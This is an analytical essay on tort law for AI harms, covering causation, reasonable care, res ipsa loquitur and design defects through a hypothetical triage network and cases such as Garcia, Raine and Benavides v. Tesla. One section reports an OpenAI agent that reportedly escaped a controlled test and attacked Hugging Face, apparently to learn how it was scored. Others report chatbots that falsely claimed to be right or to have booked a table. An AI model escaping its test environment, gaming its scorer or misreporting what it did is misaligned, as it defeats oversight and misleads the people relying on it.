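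The section bars less than it seems to. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section expressly lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. It lists this evidence under "any other affirmative defense", which is slightly odd because the claimant normally has to prove causation. The triage developer could not escape liability by arguing that the network made the decision, but could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen a decision of this kind.

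A detailed explanation of an output may therefore become more useful to defendants in California. A developer who can no longer blame the system's autonomy has a reason to show that the error came from a very unusual combination of inputs.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Litigants have tested some of these arguments in American suits over chatbots, though mostly at an early stage. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents claimants in such cases, Garcia's complaint alleged that his death was the predictable result of the defendants' conduct. The defendants replied that they had no special relationship with him and so owed him no duty.

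In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) to continue. At that stage the court had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so it did not decide whether the app caused the death.

The court agreed that a defendant in Florida is not liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty. Such a duty can come from custody and control, as when a hospital confines a patient, but Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others and who can control that risk. The court held that releasing the app, as Garcia described it, met this test.

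This is a very general kind of foreseeability, used to establish a duty. A jury would still have had to consider proximate cause for this particular death. The allegations that supported foreseeability were about people rather than the model's calculations. Google had allegedly refused to release an earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text.

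The claim that the company had failed to warn of the app's dangers raised proximate cause directly. In Florida, a claimant who did not read a warning, or already knew of the danger, can't prove that a better warning would have helped. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged a habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's technology. The court found it enough that she said she would have kept him off the app had she known the risks.

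The court also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. Garcia had complained that the app lacked age checks and that its chatbots imitated human mannerisms. The court wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which resembles a but-for statement about the company's choices. The court did not need an explanation of why the model wrote any particular reply, so a claimant who challenges the design can avoid that question, at least until trial.

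Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case before trial in January 2026. The court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms. The settlement is not a finding on causation, and the early ruling is the only guidance the case offers other courts.

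### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for strict product liability and negligence, among other claims. In the complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices.

Much of the parents' evidence on foreseeability comes from OpenAI's automated moderation. They say the software had dozens of their son's earlier conversations about suicide as context and had correctly identified injuries in photographs he uploaded, yet scored his final image at 0% for self-harm risk. An explanation of that score might show an obscure flaw in how the software classified that one photograph, which OpenAI could call unforeseeable. But the parents' case doesn't depend on that photograph. They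 describe the kind of harm as a chatbot making a suicidal teenager's crisis worse. The earlier flags support their claim that this was foreseeable, whether or not any employee read them, because a court considers what a reasonable company would have noticed.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law, the company relied partly on his statement to the chatbot that he had shown signs of risk for several years before using it. In the filing, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It added that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide.

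These defences need different evidence. The earlier signs of risk mainly support an argument about factual cause, that he might have died anyway. They are weaker evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, because safeguards are meant to protect vulnerable users. The misuse argument concerns his own act, but a term forbidding such conversations may weaken the company's defence, because it suggests that OpenAI expected users to start them. California's new section doesn't bar either defence, because neither blames the AI's autonomy.

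No court has decided between these accounts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others in early 2026. By July the group had grown to about two dozen and lawyers expected at least 50, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court approved the claimants' lead lawyers in August. The reported arguments on both sides use conversation logs, moderation scores and design decisions, not an account of how the model calculated its replies.

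### The shooting suits

When a user harms other people, the intervening act is a crime. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

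OpenAI describes the harm narrowly, as this man's plan. The widow would do better with a broader description, such as a user seeking help with an attack on a crowd. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment, an argument she opposed in October (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor had filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The reported arguments concern what OpenAI knew and whether it had a duty, and none appears to rely on an explanation of how ChatGPT works.

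OpenAI made a similar argument on 7 December 2026 in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

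Those numbers are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but if many of the refused prompts were about violence, the claimants can say that OpenAI had 1,800 signs of danger from one account. Under the Taskforce's approach to misuse, the dispute would then move to whether OpenAI could and should have prevented the attack.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a controlled test and attacked the platform without direct human instruction. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit is only a few weeks old, and the claim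 is still an allegation.

If section 1714.46 applies to a suit by the state, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously. It could still argue that nobody would have foreseen an attack on another company. California could answer by describing the risk more broadly, as the risk that agents under test will look for ways to learn how the test is scored.

The agents' records might help to choose between these descriptions, because investigators inferred from them that the agents wanted to understand the scorer. If that is why the agents broke in, it links the break-in to a kind of behaviour that a developer could have looked for in earlier tests. The state would still need evidence that OpenAI had seen such behaviour before July, or should have, because investigators didn't work out the motive until August.

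## Can an explanation show a lack of reasonable care?

To prove breach, the claimant must show that a reasonable developer, with the knowledge available at the time, would have acted differently before the injury. Foreseeable harm does not by itself show that the developer was careless.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), spinal anaesthetics paralysed two patients because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Nobody knew of this danger when the hospital treated them, so the hospital was not careless. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites the case for the rule that courts don't impose liability for a risk that was unknown at the time. An expert's explanation of the triage mark likewise comes too late to show a lack of reasonable care.

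### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A person who fails to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Berz notes that the formula is not part of English law, although English judges weigh much the same factors without numbers.

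Suppose the triage developer considered an extra round of testing on young walk-in patients before release. With invented figures:

- The test would cost $80,000, mostly for nurses to judge how urgent each old case really was. This is B.
- Without the test, there was a 10% chance that the network had a fault that would seriously injure one such patient.
- The test would find 60% of such faults, and the developer would fix them. It would therefore lower the probability of injury by 6 percentage points, which is P.
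- The injury would cost $2 million, which is L.

P × L = 0.06 × $2,000,000 = $120,000

The test was worth more than its cost, so skipping it was careless. If the chance of a fault had been 5%, the expected loss would have been $60,000 and skipping the test would have been reasonable. Skipping it becomes careless when the chance is above about 6.7%.

With hindsight, a judge may be tempted to treat the fault as certain. P would then rise to 60% and the product to $1.2 million, and almost any test the developer left out would look like carelessness.

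Berz argues that the formula cannot be applied when a system is too opaque for anyone to estimate the risk in an individual case. This is a problem for a doctor who uses a system somebody else built, but less of one for the developer, who can measure how often a network fails without understanding why. The triage developer had no failure rate for young walk-in patients because it had left them out of the test data, and a court could well treat that gap as part of the carelessness.

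### What proves breach

Suppose two developers sell identical networks. One tested its network on 20,000 records from five hospitals and found no serious errors in any group of patients. The other used 200 records from one hospital. Both networks make the same mistake about the same kind of patient. An explanation of the mistake would be the same for both networks, but only the second developer looks careless.

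The claimant therefore needs evidence of what the developer did. Lawfare says the question is whether a system's creators were careful enough in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining it. Test plans show which patients the developer decided to leave out of testing. Known failure rates show what risk it accepted, and reports of earlier incidents show what it had a chance to fix. Industry standards show what other developers thought necessary, though a whole industry can be careless.

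HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports the draft's view that it may be hard to assess whether a developer took reasonable care in programming if the software developed in ways opaque even to that developer. But people still choose the data, the tests and the release date, and they usually leave records of those choices. A court can assess those choices without an explanation of the model's weights.

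Standards are currently the weakest of these kinds of evidence. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) hopes that people will catalogue the cases AI systems get wrong, and that the lessons will become best practice and then part of the legal standard of care. He sees three obstacles: companies keep their failures secret, systems trained on local data may each fail differently, and the technology changes faster than case law.

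Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a standard that needs no evidence about the developer's conduct. An algorithm would count as negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same job. Suppose nurses sort 900,000 patients a year and injure 90 through wrong decisions, while networks sort 100,000 and injure 5. The combined rate is 95 per million. A network that injures 80 per million would pass, although the average network injures only 50. If networks later sort 900,000 patients and nurses 100,000, with each group's injury rate unchanged, the combined rate falls to 55 and the same network would fail.

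This is simple to apply, and it gets stricter as AI improves. But it could also excuse the triage developer, because a network with an excellent overall record could be wrong about every young, urgent patient who walks in, if there are few of them.

### Two rulings on chatbot errors

Courts have begun to decide whether companies are at fault when a chatbot gives false information. In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and received an incorrect campus address. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot's replies included an insistence that it was right, a promise to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and an invitation to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, and by the end of January 2026 the court had dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed.

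Sixth Tone reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. The court found no fault by the company, according to MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026). The ruling does not give chatbot companies general protection. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* compares four such cases from China, Germany and the United States and concludes that courts are increasingly holding providers responsible.

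Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* contrasts the lack of English authority with *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had misdescribed its refund rules. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rules were on the airline's website, so the tribunal could see the error without knowing how the chatbot produced it.

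### An explanation as a warning

An explanation that comes too late to prove carelessness in one case can prove it in a later one. Suppose an expert in the first triage lawsuit shows that the network marks every young walk-in patient "not urgent". The developer now knows about the fault and roughly how to fix it. For $20,000, it could send all such patients to a nurse. If there is a 30% chance that the fault will seriously injure another patient in the coming year, and the change would remove that risk, P × L is $600,000, far more than the change would cost. A developer who did nothing would have a very weak defence if a second patient was injured and sued.

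The hospital would be in the same position if it knew of the expert's findings and kept using the network unchanged.

Ignoring a warning can be careless even if the warning is uncertain. If an attribution suggests that a network relies heavily on a patient's postcode, a careful developer would at least change some postcodes and see whether the output changes, because this check is quick and easy. An unfaithful explanation can do harm by leading the developer to look for the wrong fault. Whether believing it was careless would depend largely on whether the developer tested it before acting on it.

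In *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily, Zhang (张, 2026) reports that an AI app told a customer in Zhenjiang in May 2026 that it had reserved a restaurant table, although it had no means of making reservations. When Zhang later tried the same app, it replied that it could not book directly. Tao Qian, a law professor whom Zhang interviewed, thinks a provider should offer an easy way to complain, check complaints promptly and correct the errors. The customer's complaint was enough to reveal the problem without an explanation of the model's calculation. American federal courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof that the original design was careless, but a complaint can show what the provider knew when the next customer relied on the app.

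If courts considered only what developers actually knew, developers would have a reason not to look for faults. Negligence law partly avoids this problem because courts also consider what a reasonable developer would have found out.

### Is it careless not to use explanation tools?

A claimant could go further and argue that the developer should have used explanation methods during testing. The best evidence for this is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. As Selbst recounts, Rich Caruana and colleagues built it so that people could read what it had learned, and they found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was a real pattern in the hospital's records, probably because people with asthma notice breathing problems sooner and get emergency treatment. An opaque model would have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing, and a system that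 used the pattern to decide who needed treatment would have put patients with asthma in danger.

Explanation tools might also have helped the triage developer. Its test data contained no young walk-in patients, so ordinary tests could not reveal how the network treated them. But the data did contain young patients who came by ambulance and older patients who walked in. With an older ambulance patient as the baseline, SHAP would attribute the "not urgent" rating entirely to age for the young ambulance patients and entirely to manner of arrival for the older walk-ins. The developer could have seen that being young or walking in was enough by itself for the network to rate a patient "not urgent", and any nurse would have objected that young people also have heart attacks.

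There are good arguments on the other side. Selbst warns that interpretability is "not a panacea", because people notice only the errors that conflict with what they already know. If the pneumonia model had linked lower risk to skin cancer instead of asthma, doctors would not have known whether to believe it. The tools can also mislead, since SHAP did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. A developer who relied on a reassuring attribution might test less. Because so many methods disagree, it is also hard to say which one a reasonable developer would have used.

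An unreliable tool can still be worth using if it is cheap. Suppose running a tool and reviewing its results costs $5,000 and would catch only a tenth of the faults assumed in the earlier calculation. The expected loss it would prevent, P × L, is then 0.1 × 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $20,000, so the tool is worth its cost. But if it also raises 20 false alarms that cost $1,000 each to investigate, the burden rises to $25,000, which is more than the expected loss prevented, and a reasonable developer could leave the tool out.

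A claimant will usually do better to argue that the developer failed to test the network on a particular group than that it failed to use explanation tools, because a failure to test is easier to prove and doesn't depend on a disputed method. The argument about explanation tools is stronger if similar developers routinely used them, or if test results looked odd and the developer didn't try to find out why.

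### The person who relies on the output

A nurse who acts on the triage mark did not choose the training data, so the nurse's conduct has to be judged by what a reasonable nurse would have done given the same mark and the same patient.

Selbst argues that many AI systems will leave such users with no way to be careful. A person can easily check whether a car's software has recognised a dog. But people often use AI because it finds patterns that they can't see, so they may be unable to tell a mistake from a discovery. If it was reasonable to adopt the system, Selbst says, it can't be negligent to miss an error that no human could detect. Otherwise negligence would become strict liability. On this view, the overall number of injuries might fall, but the people who were still injured would lose their claims against users.

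An explanation changes this result for some errors. A doctor who could see that the pneumonia model had lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because of asthma might be careless not to overrule the model. Experience can also help. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis detection system at Duke University's hospitals, where staff developed new expertise and intuitions about the system over time.

Selbst's argument applies better to predicting which drug will work than to triage. In triage, a nurse can look at the patient, take a pulse and ask about chest pain without an explanation of the network.

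### How explanations move liability

In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary medical systems. The "Oracle" gives a diagnosis without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" explains itself as well as a human doctor would. They argue that explanations move liability from the system's maker to the doctor using it, because a doctor who can review the reasoning is expected to catch mistakes in it.

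They also argue that the Oracle encourages doctors to agree with it for their own protection. Let p be the probability that the system is right, L the doctor's cost if solely liable, and S the smaller cost if the maker shares the blame:

- A doctor who always agrees pays S when the system is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × S.
- A doctor who always disagrees pays L when the system is right, so the expected cost is p × L.

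If L is 100 and S is 50, agreeing with the system costs the doctor less on average whenever the system is right more than a third of the time. At an accuracy of 70%, agreeing costs an average of 15 and disagreeing costs 70. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors put their own protection ahead of the patient's interests.

With the AI Colleague, a doctor who agrees with a wrong diagnosis bears the whole loss, and so has more reason to check it. Wei and colleagues score both the doctor's diligence and the quality of the explanations from 0 to 1. For a system that is right 70% of the time, their formula makes checking worthwhile when the explanations are perfect and the doctor's diligence is at least 0.5. If the explanations score 0.5, the doctor's diligence must be at least about 0.81.

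These figures come from formulas that Wei and colleagues chose, not from measurements of doctors. The model of the Oracle counts every wrong disagreement as a breach, but a doctor who disagrees for a good reason and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily been negligent. The model also leaves out what the doctor learns by examining the patient, which may greatly lower the probability that the system is right in that case.

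The incentive for makers is more worrying. If explanations move liability to doctors, a maker gains by supplying explanations whether or not they are faithful. Wei and colleagues propose that the maker should be liable if an unfaithful explanation misleads a diligent doctor by making a wrong diagnosis look right or a right one look wrong. That seems correct, but the doctor would need an expert to prove that the explanation was unfaithful.

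### When may a clinician rely on a system?

English courts judge doctors by the practice of their profession. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz uses these tests to work out when clinicians may or must rely on AI:

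| The clinician | Conditions |
|---|---|
| May use the system | Regulators have approved it, and the patient has given informed consent |
| Must use it or justify not doing so | A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, also recommends it, and clinicians know its purpose, data and limits |
| Must follow an output or justify not doing so | The clinician can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it |
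| Must check further before relying on an output | The patient is outside the system's intended scope, other evidence contradicts the output, or the stakes are grave and no reason is visible |

Berz argues that better average accuracy is not enough, because a system can outperform most doctors and still fail a particular group. She cites one study in which groups of AI models beat 85% of doctors on realistic written cases, and another in which models used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

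The requirement of an understandable output is the most doubtful part of the proposal. Berz suggests LIME, SHAP and maps that highlight the important parts of a scan, but these methods can give a doctor a convincing but false reason to follow a wrong output. Doctors also prescribe drugs based on good trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Berz replies that standards for testing AI are much less developed than those for drugs. If so, better trials of AI would be a more direct remedy than explanations.

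Another of her suggestions is more useful for the triage example. The screen could warn the user that a patient is unlike those in the training data. A nurse who ignored that warning would be easy to criticise.

### Professionals who use AI, or don't

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats AI as a tool like any other. A court will hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that this is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Professionals should investigate a system before using it, check that someone has tested it for the task, and be able to explain to clients in broad terms how it works. According to Legal Futures, the Taskforce thinks anyone who fails to oversee a system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent".

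A radiologist could meet the requirement to understand the tool broadly by knowing what it can detect, how often it misses tumours and which patients its makers tested it on. This is much less than an explanation of each output.

If a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that there was no breach, and the patient may have to pursue the system's developer or supplier. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society has warned in a report that clinicians could instead end up with all the liability for defective systems, because current law doesn't clearly define AI systems as products.

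Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce's examples are a radiologist who ignores a system that is effective at finding tumours, and a solicitor who doesn't suggest an AI tool to a client with a huge number of documents to review. The test is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used it. Clyde & Co point out that the patient must also prove what proper use of the AI would have shown. An expert can test this by running the original scan through the version of the system available at the time, if both still exist.

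## When can a claimant win without explaining the output?

A claimant can sometimes prove carelessness from the accident alone. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window and hit a man in the street. He couldn't say why it had fallen, and the court held that he didn't need to, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It traditionally has three conditions:

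- Accidents of this kind ordinarily don't happen without negligence.
- The defendant controlled whatever caused the accident.
- The claimant did not cause it.

In most American states, a jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a stronger version, under which the defendant must prove that they took adequate care. The rule especially helps people who could not have seen what happened, such as a New York patient who was unconscious when a surgeon left a pad inside her abdomen.

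In the triage example, the control requirement is a problem because the hospital ran the network and the developer trained it. The third Restatement of Torts replaces that requirement with a test of whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by the class of people to which the defendant belongs. The patient would still have to show that wrong marks usually come from careless developers, rather than from careless hospitals or no carelessness at all.

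That depends on the kind of error. Suppose 100 developers sell triage networks and 20 of them are careless. With invented error rates:

| Error | Errors per 100,000 urgent patients, careful developer | Same, careless developer | Share of all such errors that carelessness caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any urgent patient marked "not urgent" | 1,000 | 3,000 | 29% |
| A patient with almost no blood pressure marked "not urgent" | 1 | 50 | 91% |

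The last column counts only the extra errors, since a careless developer's network would have made some mistakes even if the developer had taken proper care. Carelessness triples the ordinary errors, but an ordinary error is still probably not the result of carelessness. Res ipsa loquitur would help a claimant only with the second kind of error.

An explanation could sometimes move a case from the first row to the second. If it showed that the network had ignored a dangerously low blood pressure, the patient could argue that careful developers rarely sell a network that does that.

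### The malfunction doctrine

American product liability has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) on product liability, a jury may infer that a product was defective without proof of the specific defect. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale.

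In one of the Restatement's examples, a new blender shatters while its owner is making a milkshake. The owner doesn't have to say which part failed, or whether the defect was in its design or manufacture. Dickinson cites *Russell v. Whirlpool* (2012), in which a federal appeals court accepted circumstantial evidence that a refrigerator had started a fire. The European Union's new directive has a comparable presumption for obvious malfunctions.

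The triage patient could use this doctrine if the screen had shown the previous patient's mark or the program had frozen. The hospital's records might rule out a typing error, and nobody would have to discuss the network's weights. A wrong mark from a network that is running normally is a harder case, because networks without defects also make mistakes.

### The Toyota cases

The closest software precedent comes from lawsuits over Toyota cars that drivers said accelerated by themselves. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, it sped up and would not stop. The crash badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

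Michael Barr, an expert on the software inside machines, examined Toyota's source code, the program as its engineers had written it. He testified at the trial in 2013 that the car could have accelerated like this:

1. A single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the tasks, which are small programs that run side by side on the engine's computer.
2. That task controlled the throttle and also ran several of the safety checks, so its failure could leave the throttle open and disable those checks.
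3. The monitor that should have noticed a stopped task could miss it.

Tests on a Camry supported this account. But Barr could not show which bug, if any, had corrupted the memory in Bookout's car. The computer kept no record of a stopped task, and nobody could reproduce the event. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's system for the US government reported finding no proof in 2011 that the electronics had caused such incidents, though they did not rule it out.

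The jury also had evidence from the road, including skid marks that Bookout's lawyers attributed to the parking brake. It found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's family. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant. No appeal court reviewed the verdict, and it does not bind other courts.

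A federal court in California took a similar view in 2013. It let claims against Toyota continue although the claimants' expert was "unable to identify with certainty a precise software bug" that could open the throttle, as Dickinson quotes the ruling. Dickinson treats the litigation as an example of res ipsa loquitur. That understates the claimants' evidence in *Bookout*, where Barr had the source code and a detailed account of how the failure could happen. The claimants had to show that this account was more probable than a mistake with the pedals, which they could do without finding the exact bug.

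The precedent applies best to the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the program that fetches the patient's record. A throttle that opens by itself has clearly malfunctioned, but when the triage network marks a patient wrongly, all the code may have run as the programmers intended.

### Which kind of defect is a wrong output?

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect, and an explanation of one output adds something different to each:

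| Defect | What it means | In the triage example | What an explanation of this patient's mark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | The hospital received a damaged copy of the network | Very little, since an expert can compare the copy with the original |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | The network marks unfamiliar patients itself instead of referring them to a nurse | A clue to what the developer should have changed |
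| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | The developer didn't tell the hospital that it had never tested young walk-in patients | Perhaps which limitation the warning should have mentioned |

The classification matters because liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. The drift towards negligence has affected the other two kinds, as Dickinson notes.

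A patient's claim over a wrong mark from the triage network belongs under design defect. A manufacturing defect normally makes one unit different from the others, but every undamaged copy of the network would give this patient the same mark. The patient could argue that the developer intended a network that recognises urgent cases, so a wrong mark departs from the intended design, but that argument would make every error a manufacturing defect.

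Training makes the line between manufacturing and design defects less clear. Suppose the developer's data and settings usually produce a network that marks this patient urgent, but one training run in ten produces a network that does not, and the developer sold one of those networks. It resembles a bad bottle from a good production line, but the developer chose it, tested it and copied it for every customer, which looks more like a design decision. The patient would have a better manufacturing claim if a contractor had labelled heart attacks "not urgent" against the developer's written instructions. Retraining could reveal the unusual run and the labelling records could reveal the contractor's error, but an explanation of the finished network's output could reveal neither.

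The consumer-expectation test is one of two main tests courts use for design defects. Under it, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Patients may well expect a hospital not to dismiss a heart attack because the person is young, but few know how often a triage network should be wrong. Neither kind of expectation depends on how the network calculates its output.

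The risk-utility test compares the product with a reasonable alternative, using a balance much like the Hand formula's. Suppose that referring unfamiliar patients to a nurse would prevent six serious injuries a year but cause two by lengthening the queue. The alternative would be safer by four injuries a year. If it caused seven, the original design would be safer, even though the alternative would have saved this patient. An explanation of one mark can't show how many injuries the alternative would prevent or cause, so an expert would need to test both designs on many patients.

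### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants challenged Tesla's design choices without addressing the neural network's internal workings. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

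Much of the evidence came from the car's logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but gave no audible alert about any of them and never applied the emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot switched off and showed a visual alert. At the speed it was travelling, the car would cover about 46 metres in that time, but would need about 55 metres to stop even if the driver braked instantly at 7 metres per second squared.

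The claimants did not need an expert to work out why the car detected the SUV and did nothing. A Tesla representative had admitted that in 2019 the emergency braking would not activate in a collision at a T-intersection, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* reports. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) adds that the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data and could neither brake nor steer. The braking system had worked as designed, so the argument was about the design. The claimants criticised three choices:

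- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system.
- It checked for hands on the wheel, and did not use a camera to see whether the driver was watching the road.
- The emergency braking ignored obstacles outside the car's lane.

The claimants also had to prove causation. Their expert Alan Moore relied on the logs of McGee's earlier driving. Over three months, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because McGee was inattentive, including once on the final trip. Each of these "strikeouts" lasted only until he parked and restarted, which took him two and a half minutes on average. Moore argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash, because either Autopilot would have been unavailable that day and McGee would have had to pay attention, or the threat of losing it for a week would have made him drive more carefully.

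Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in force on the day of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom called this argument persuasive but let Moore testify, because an expert does not need to be certain and the jury could decide how much weight to give his opinion.

Moore made the right kind of but-for comparison for a claim against a developer. He supposed a different Tesla rule about suspensions and predicted what the driver would have done under it. The prediction was weak because his "empirical study" of how drivers react to suspensions consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, and he accepted that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot. Explaining the car's vision network would not have strengthened the prediction, which was about a person's behaviour.

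Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and because no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Tesla's expert had driven three other makes of car towards the side of a parked SUV at night, at about McGee's speed. Bloom admitted those tests but excluded daytime tests in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles per hour. The night tests are good evidence against the complaint about emergency braking, but not against the claim that a driver without Autopilot would have kept his eyes on the road.

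In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Angulo's award is 33% of his losses, which the jury valued at $70 million.

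The jury did not specify which design theory it accepted. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury agreed with the complaints about unsuitable roads and driver attention. The jury also heard allegations that Tesla had hidden crash data. Tesla says these allegations prejudiced the jury and that the judge had found no bad faith.

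Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict would make manufacturers the insurers of every injury related to their innovative products. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

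### Existing doctrines or strict liability?

In *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, Lior argues that tort law is flexible enough to deal with opaque systems. Among other doctrines, she would use respondeat superior, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work. She would treat the AI system as the employee and whoever could best supervise it as the employer. At first this would often be the developer, and later more often the owner or operator. But an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, so courts would need a standard for deciding when a network's behavior counts as careless. Diamantis's comparison with the average for humans and AI systems is one candidate.

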